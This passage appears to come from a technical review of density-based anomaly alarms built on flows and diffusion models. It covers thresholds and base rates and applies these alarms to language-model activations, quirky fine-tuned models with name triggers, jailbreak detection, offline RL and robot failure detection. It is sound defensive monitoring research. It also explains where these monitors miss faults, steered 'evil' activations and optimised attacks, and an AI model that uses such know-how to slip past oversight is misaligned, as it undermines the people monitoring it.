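Barkley and colleagues use the score–curvature ratio. For a standard Gaussian with d coordinates, the score s is −x and the ratio is ‖x‖²/d, which is close to 1 for typical samples and close to 0.25 for samples from the half-width Gaussian. They fit a one-dimensional density to the ratios of normal inputs and flag rare values in either direction. They chose the noise level (about 0.09) on a separate pair of datasets and kept it for all the others.

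Path-shape scores have produced some of the highest AUROCs, but some of their results are strange. Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*, summarize the denoising errors along the path in six numbers, without retraining the diffusion model for each normal dataset. Their AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 0.994 with a model trained on CelebA faces and 0.001 with one trained on ImageNet. With both models, the score separated two very similar collections of small photographs almost perfectly, but in opposite directions, so it may be responding to something other than what the pictures show. Bomatter and colleagues point to a related problem with an earlier path-shape method, whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the faces to 32×32 instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 pictures.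 Enlarging had blurred the CIFAR-10 pictures, which made the two datasets easy to tell apart.

Published AUROCs also transfer poorly between models. For CelebA against SVHN, the complexity correction had an AUROC of 0.077 with the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues, 0.800 with the ResFlow of Kim and Yoon, and 0.972 with a diffusion model in the comparison by Abdi and colleagues. Anyone setting up an alarm therefore has to test the chosen score on the model they will use.

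### How much error one decision can bear

The model families differ in which quantity they use to score a single input and in how much computation the score takes. The figures are for CIFAR-10 pixels.

| Model | What the score is | Network runs per decision | Error in a single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow trained on clean data | exact log-density | 1 | rounding and pixel noise |
| Flow trained on noised data | exact log-density of the input plus fresh noise | 1 per noise draw | varies with the draw |
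| Diffusion model, bound | lower bound, estimated from random draws | 1 per draw | about 1,550 nats with one draw, plus an unknown gap |
| Diffusion or flow matching, ODE | integral along a path | about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward | solver error and probe noise |
| F2D2 | learned estimate of the integral | 8 | typically about 870 nats |

Only errors that differ between inputs do damage, and how much depends on the alarm's margin, the distance between typical normal and typical abnormal scores. Suppose normal scores have a standard deviation of 100 nats, abnormal scores have the same spread and lie 300 nats further out, and the operator accepts 5% false alarms. If all scores are Gaussian and the error is independent of the input, the alarm catches:

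| Standard deviation of the error, in nats | Share of abnormal inputs caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 33 | 89% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 870 | 10% |
| 1,550 | 7% |

The alarm loses almost no detections when the error is a third of the natural spread, and a quarter of them when the error equals the spread. With an error of 870 nats, it does little better than flagging 5% of all pictures at random. Averaging 100 draws of the diffusion bound reduces the error from 1,550 nats to 155, but the alarm still catches only 49% of the pictures it should flag. Part of F2D2's error may be a shift shared by all pictures, in which case it would do better than the table suggests.

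The divergence is usually the weak point of the ODE calculation. *Generative Models* (2026) describes a single random probe per input as common practice, which is fine for a test-set average. *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* (2025) treats such random estimates as inadequate for scoring individual inputs and trains a network to predict the trace instead. This removes the randomness, but the network's errors are hard to bound on unfamiliar inputs. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025) keeps the estimate random and unbiased but uses a more refined method, Hutch++. The leading term of its variance bound shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of probes, rather than as the inverse.

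All of this takes less compute when done on representations. Ding and colleagues trained their diffusion model in about 12 minutes on one GPU and computed 1,500 ODE likelihoods per second. Barkley and colleagues' score adds 5.4 milliseconds to a run of Qwen3-4B, a language model whose vectors have 2,560 coordinates.

A shortcut for computing density may measure something else, so it needs checking. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) scores a proposed robot action a with one backward step through a flow-matching model, and treats a large ‖a − v(a, 1)‖² as a sign that the action is unusual. For straight paths and noise with mean zero, the exact velocity at t = 1 equals a, so a perfect network would give every action a score of zero. Any signal comes from the network's errors, which are plausibly larger on unfamiliar actions. The score can still work, but it does not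 approximate density, and training the model better could make it less useful.

### The threshold

Without abnormal examples, an operator can still fix the false-alarm rate. Score n normal inputs that played no part in training, and compare each new score s with theirs:

p-value = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as s) ÷ (n + 1).

The alarm sounds when the p-value is at most the accepted false-alarm rate. With 199 held-out inputs and a rate of 5%, it sounds when at most nine of them score as high as the new input. The false-alarm guarantee requires only that new normal inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. It holds for any score, however inaccurate, because a bad score reduces detections without adding false alarms. The preprocessing, solver steps and number of noise draws must be the same for the held-out and new inputs.

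The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets. The true false-alarm rate of a particular alarm varies around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for 199 held-out inputs and about 0.2 points for 9,999.

Held-out data are better than training data for setting the threshold. When Järve and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 features, the likelihoods of normal test images fell below those of the training images, probably from overfitting, so a threshold set on the training images would have flagged too many normal ones. Baumgartner and colleagues instead take their threshold from a statistical table, since their flow should turn normal time series into Gaussian noise. This works only if the flow has learned to do so, which they check by running the same test on the training series.

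### The base rate

A low false-alarm rate can still overwhelm an operator with false alarms when bad inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are bad, and the alarm catches 90% of the bad inputs and falsely flags 5% of the normal ones. The operator then gets 90 true alarms and 49,995 false ones.

- Real alarms: 90.
- False alarms: 5% of 999,900, or 49,995.
- Share of alarms that are real: 90 ÷ 50,085, or 0.18%.

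About one alarm in 557 is real. This share looks higher on test sets because they usually contain far more abnormal inputs than real traffic does. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich et al., 2026) uses a flow-matching likelihood to detect queries that aim to copy a classifier. Its threshold, set on held-out legitimate queries, caught 96.5% of the queries from one attack and falsely flagged 17% of the legitimate ones. The test had 200 queries of each kind, so 85% of the alarms were real. If one query in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 1,760 would be real.

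If the alarm in the example still caught 90 bad inputs, its false-alarm rate would have to be 0.009% for half of its alarms to be real. Setting a threshold for that rate takes at least about 11,000 held-out normal inputs, and with that minimum the threshold would be the highest score among them. The stricter threshold also misses more bad inputs. The error-free alarm from the Gaussian example has an AUROC of 0.983 and catches 91% of abnormal inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 23% at 0.009%. AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, so it gives almost no information about performance at the tiny rates that matter when bad inputs are rare.

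A second check can do more than a stricter threshold. Suppose every flagged input goes to a slower test that also catches 90% of bad inputs and falsely flags 1% of normal ones. Of the 50,085 alarms, 81 real and about 500 false ones remain, so 14% of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes the two tests make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same encoder's features.

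## Density alarms on language-model activations and in systems that act

A language model computes a representation of its input text, so an alarm can score the model's own activations and needs no separate encoder. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer outputs a vector of numbers. This vector has 2,048 coordinates in Llama1B, a small open model from Meta, and 4,096 in Llama8B. Unlike text, these vectors are continuous, so flows and diffusion models apply to them directly. Anyone who runs the model can collect a billion of them from ordinary documents, without labelling examples of bad behaviour. This helps because developers may have no examples of the behaviour they worry about most.

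### What an unusual activation can indicate

A low density means that an activation vector is unlike those in the training data. The cause might be a hidden trigger planted during training, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals (a jailbreak), or a harmless question in a language that is rare in the training data. The density does not distinguish between these causes, so someone still has to check what set off the alarm.

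Activations can also look ordinary during bad behaviour. Web pages contain many threats and lies, so a density model fitted to activations on web text may assign high density to the activations that produce a threat. An operator could fit the model to a narrower set, such as activations from approved uses, but then every new topic would count as an anomaly.

Scoring tokens one at a time can miss an unusual sequence of vectors that are each common. It also multiplies false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens sets off about ten, which adds to the base-rate problem described earlier.

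### A generative model of a billion activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model called the Generative Latent Prior (GLP). They ran one billion tokens of web text through a Llama model and recorded each token's vector at the middle layer. They then rescaled every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 and trained GLP with the straight-path flow-matching recipe given earlier.

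The network is a stack of feed-forward blocks modelled on those of Llama 3, with a skip connection around each block. It has no attention layers because it handles each token's vector separately. The noise level multiplies the gate inside each block. The blocks are twice as wide as the activation vector and double in width again inside. Luo and colleagues found that a wide network was critical for good samples. The largest GLP for Llama1B has 3.3 billion parameters, more than Llama1B itself. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU.

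Generated activations can't be judged by eye, so Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 of them with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance, which is the FID formula without the image classifier. The distance fell from 0.68 to 0.53 as the GLP grew from 0.5 billion to 3.3 billion parameters. Two sets of real activations are 0.22 apart, which is the lowest distance to expect from a generator. For Llama8B, the GLP's distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations.

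These distances are weak evidence that GLP has learned anything complicated, because a single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would also score close to the floor. In a more informative test, Luo and colleagues mixed real Llama8B activations half and half with noise, cleaned them with GLP in 20 steps, and put the results back into the language model. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when they replaced the activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few learned features.

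The training loss falls smoothly with the amount of computation C:

loss = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169),

where C is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest Llama1B model, C is about 2 × 10¹⁹ and the formula gives 0.76. Halving the remaining gap of 0.24 would take 60 times as much computation. For comparison, if the rescaled coordinates were independent Gaussians, even a perfect network would have a loss of π/2, or 1.57. GLP clearly exploits structure in the activations, but the loss does not show how much of it is simple correlation, which a single Gaussian also captures.

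### Pulling edited activations back

Luo and colleagues use GLP mainly to repair edited activations. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept, but a strong push often ruins the text. In one example, a steered model asked to finish a sentence about government plans wrote an endless run of zeros. With GLP, it wrote about a new railway line.

The repair takes three steps:

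1. Add the steering vector and rescale the result.
2. Mix it half and half with Gaussian noise.
3. Run GLP's sampler from that noise level back to zero in 20 steps, and undo the rescaling.

More noise gives GLP more freedom to correct the vector but preserves less of the edit. On Llama8B, the correction improved the balance between concept strength and fluency when steering with autoencoder features, sentiment directions, and "persona vectors" for three character traits. The gain was largest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

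The persona experiment also bears on alarms, because one of its traits was evil. At the same fluency, the repaired activations expressed this trait more strongly than the unrepaired ones. Moving activations towards the learned distribution therefore did not remove the bad behaviour, and an alarm based on that distribution might well not flag the repaired activations.

Luo and colleagues never compute a likelihood with GLP. They suggest, as future work, that a high denoising loss might flag unusual activations. This would need testing, because it can miss abnormal inputs that are easy to denoise. GLP's internal units may be more useful for detection. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, the best single GLP unit for each task had an average AUROC of 0.87 on Llama8B, compared with 0.82 for the language model's own neurons and 0.76 for autoencoder features. But choosing the unit takes labelled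 examples, which gives up the main advantage of a density, that it can be fitted without labels.

### Alarms on "quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested activation alarms on models with a known fault. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They trained the alarms on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names and tested them on hard questions with 12 new names of each type, where the alarms had to rank Bob-type prompts as more unusual.

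An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset except modular addition, so the earlier alarms were probably detecting the names.

One alarm used a normalizing flow that maps activations to independent Laplace variables, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians. The flow was trained on activations from the original Llama, before fine-tuning. The table gives AUROCs for Llama, combined across layers. The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

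| Dataset | Flow density | Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output | Mahalanobis distance on raw activations | Local outlier factor on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.489 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.426 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.882 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.497 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 |
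| Sentiment | 0.565 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.488 |
| City populations | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.491 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.497 | 0.491 | 0.517 | 0.583 |
| Sentence inference | 0.522 | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.457 | 0.340 | 0.365 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.581 | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.762 |

Llama had not learned the quirk on the last three datasets, so there was nothing to detect. Without them, the averages are 0.62 for the flow density, 0.86 for both Mahalanobis distances and 0.84 for the local outlier factor. The science questions were also flawed because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard set. On sentiment and city populations, Llama did learn the quirk, but every alarm in the table performed close to chance.

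EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, suggests that the flow density did badly because either the fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had moved all the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. The density therefore did little to distinguish the quirky activations from the rest. Computing the Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output solves this because it takes the mean and covariance from the trusted questions. The results then match those on raw activations to within 0.03 on every dataset, so the flow added little. EleutherAI also describes the density score as the Laplace density of the transformed vector alone, which would leave out the flow's volume change, so the score would not be a full likelihood.

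EleutherAI had developed its alarms on Mistral and kept Llama aside as a final check. On city populations, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.987 with Mistral and 0.581 with Llama. The best predictor of success was the separation between the two kinds of prompt, measured as the squared distance between their average activations divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues found no good alarm where this ratio was below 0.01, and few bad ones where it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's.

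A fault can therefore change a model's answers while moving its activations very little compared with their normal variation, and an unsupervised alarm cannot identify which small movements matter. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

Alarms that also used unlabelled test data, including quirky examples, did somewhat better, and the best averaged 0.791 on Llama. Such an alarm can help an operator who collects suspicious traffic over time, but it can't catch a fault the first time it appears.

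### Jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate

The probability of text is another unsupervised signal. Tokens are discrete, so a language model gives them probabilities rather than densities, and the choice of coordinates does not matter. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, argue that a model is probably jailbroken when an "unaligned" part of it gives the text a much higher probability than the aligned part does. They tested the ratio

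log p_unaligned(text) − log p_aligned(text),

with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the aligned model and a copy fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests as the unaligned one. The test set contained seven kinds of successful jailbreak, along with harmless prompts that included some which models often refuse by mistake. The table shows the lowest and highest share of jailbreaks caught across the seven kinds, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Guessing would catch 1%.

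| Detector | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio on the prompt | 0% | 7.7% |
| Likelihood ratio on the reply | 0% | 10% |
| Aligned model's probability of the prompt | 0% | 57.6% |
| Aligned model's probability of the reply | 0.6% | 57% |
| Supervised network on activations | 66.3% | 100% |

The supervised network caught at least 56 percentage points more than the ratio on all seven kinds. Li and colleagues point out that their unaligned model is only a stand-in. The optimality guarantee for likelihood ratios does not apply, because a model that never refuses does not represent the distribution of jailbreak prompts. The ratio on replies is probably also weakened because the aligned model wrote the harmful replies itself, and so gives them a reasonable probability.

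The supervised network's advantage comes from training on labelled activations, so its results may not carry over to a new kind of attack. Attackers can also optimise against any fixed alarm, supervised or not, so its results on existing attacks overestimate how well it would work against a determined attacker.

### Density penalties in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions out. Some methods first learn a model of how the world responds, then practise in it. The practice can drift into situations the records do not cover, where the model is unreliable. A density estimate can discourage this drift.

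Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, call their version GORMPO. For each simulated step, it computes the density p of the predicted next state together with the action, and lowers the predicted reward by λu, where

u = tanh(max(τ − log p, 0)).

The threshold τ is a log-density that 99% of held-out records exceed. A step above the threshold has no penalty. Below it, u rises to 0.46 at half a nat and 0.995 at three nats. An error of a few nats near the threshold can therefore switch the penalty fully on or off, so ranking inputs correctly is not enough.

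The inputs have only 14 to 73 coordinates, which makes it practical to compare very different estimators:

- **Kernel estimate:** a small Gaussian around each of the 100 nearest training points.
- **Variational autoencoder (VAE):** a lower bound on the likelihood, tightened by importance weighting.
- **RealNVP:** a flow with six coupling layers.
- **Diffusion:** the variational bound, computed on 20 to 50 of about 1,000 steps.
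- **Neural ODE:** a continuous flow, scored by integrating its divergence.

Tumay and colleagues tested the density estimators as alarms by adding shifted Gaussian noise to real records and treating the noisy records as abnormal. The neural ODE was best on records from 379 heart patients with mechanical pumps. The VAE was best on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and RealNVP was best on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking robots. Diffusion had the lowest AUROC on the simulated robots.

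The next table shows the mean and standard deviation of the trained programs' rewards over three runs. All the programs build on MOBILE, a method that already penalizes disagreement between several learned models of the world. Tumay and colleagues removed 22% to 27.5% of the records to create gaps.

| Density penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104.0 ± 1.6 | 95.2 ± 24.5 | 116.0 ± 2.4 |
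| VAE | 106.0 ± 0.5 | 113.0 ± 0.5 | 117.0 ± 4.3 |
| RealNVP | 104.6 ± 1.2 | 95.5 ± 29.8 | 118.0 ± 2.7 |
| Diffusion | 103.0 ± 1.4 | 113.0 ± 0.6 | 117.0 ± 4.5 |
| Neural ODE | 104.8 ± 0.4 | 112.9 ± 0.6 | 49.2 ± 40.7 |

Most differences on HalfCheetah and Walker2d are about as large as the variation between runs, except that the neural ODE did very badly on Walker2d. On Hopper, three penalties raised the average by about 18 points and nearly removed the variation, as would be expected if they prevented an occasional failed run. RealNVP was the best alarm on Hopper but gave no improvement there, while diffusion was the worst alarm and tied for first place.

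The diffusion scores on Hopper were not usable as densities. The average negative log-likelihood on test records was 355,134, compared with −8 for the neural ODE, in a 14-dimensional space. A bound computed on so few steps can be extremely loose. Tumay and colleagues suspect that the low likelihoods held the penalty near its maximum of 1, which kept the program cautious everywhere. On the patient records, the diffusion penalty stayed at 0, so it had no effect.

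Density penalties could not replace the check on disagreement between models. Tumay and colleagues added density penalties to MBPO, a simpler method without that check. The best reward on HalfCheetah rose from 63.7 to 89.9, but no version of MBPO scored above 14.1 on Hopper or Walker2d.

On the patient records, the neural ODE gave the highest reward of the five estimators, and RealNVP scored best on reducing pump support while the patient was stable. Both results come from a patient simulator. In all the tasks, the researchers also chose the penalty strength λ by testing the programs in simulation, which a truly offline setting would not allow.

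Training on the full HalfCheetah records took 380 minutes with diffusion, 439 with the kernel estimate, 478 with the VAE, 574 with the neural ODE and 614 with RealNVP. These times cover whole runs on two types of GPU, and RealNVP's varied by 170 minutes. RealNVP needs one network pass per score and the diffusion model needs 20 to 50, so the ranking is weak evidence of how fast the density estimators themselves are.

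Tumay and colleagues also prove that the reward in the real world is at least the penalized reward in the learned model, minus several error terms. The density term is λε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future rewards and ε is the largest error in the log-density at any state and action. With their γ of 0.99, this term is 100λε. The guarantee needs ε to be small everywhere, including in regions without records, where training constrains a density model least. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure ε on their data.

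### Run-time failure detection for robots

A flow can also score the action a robot's controller proposes, as the one-step score in the previous section does. Scoring the camera image instead can reveal problems that don't appear in the controller's plans, such as a dropped tool.

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a density alarm for robots that learn from human demonstrations. A pretrained image network turns each patch of each demonstration image into a feature vector, and FIDeL stores the mean and standard deviation of every feature at every moment of the task. During operation, it matches the patches of a new image to the stored ones so that the total distance is as small as possible, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation. The score is the smallest total over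 all moments, so working faster or slower than the demonstrator does not by itself set off the alarm. The stored statistics amount to one Gaussian per patch and moment, with no correlations between features.

Rolland and colleagues compared this with scores from FAIL-Detect, an earlier alarm built on a continuous normalizing flow. Their BotFails dataset covers ten household and industrial tasks. F1 combines precision and recall and is computed here at the best threshold, which an operator would not know in advance.

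| Detector | BotFails AUROC | BotFails F1 | Soldering AUROC | Soldering F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDeL | 0.705 | 0.629 | 0.867 | 0.783 |
| FAIL-Detect's flow score (logpZ0) | 0.652 | 0.599 | 0.826 | 0.780 |

FIDeL won on both datasets, but by only 0.003 in F1 on soldering, and neither alarm was reliable on BotFails.

FIDeL uses held-out demonstrations to set a separate threshold for each moment and patch, and flags a picture when too many patches exceed their thresholds. A picture can be unusual for harmless reasons, such as a person walking past in the background, so a vision-language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, is used to judge whether each flagged anomaly threatens the task. The model receives the flagged picture, a description of the task, a matching demonstration picture and a map of the most unusual patches. Rolland and colleagues report a gain of 17.38% in failure-detection accuracy on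 BotFails over existing methods. In their soldering example, the check by the vision-language model removed false alarms but also caused the system to miss a few real failures.
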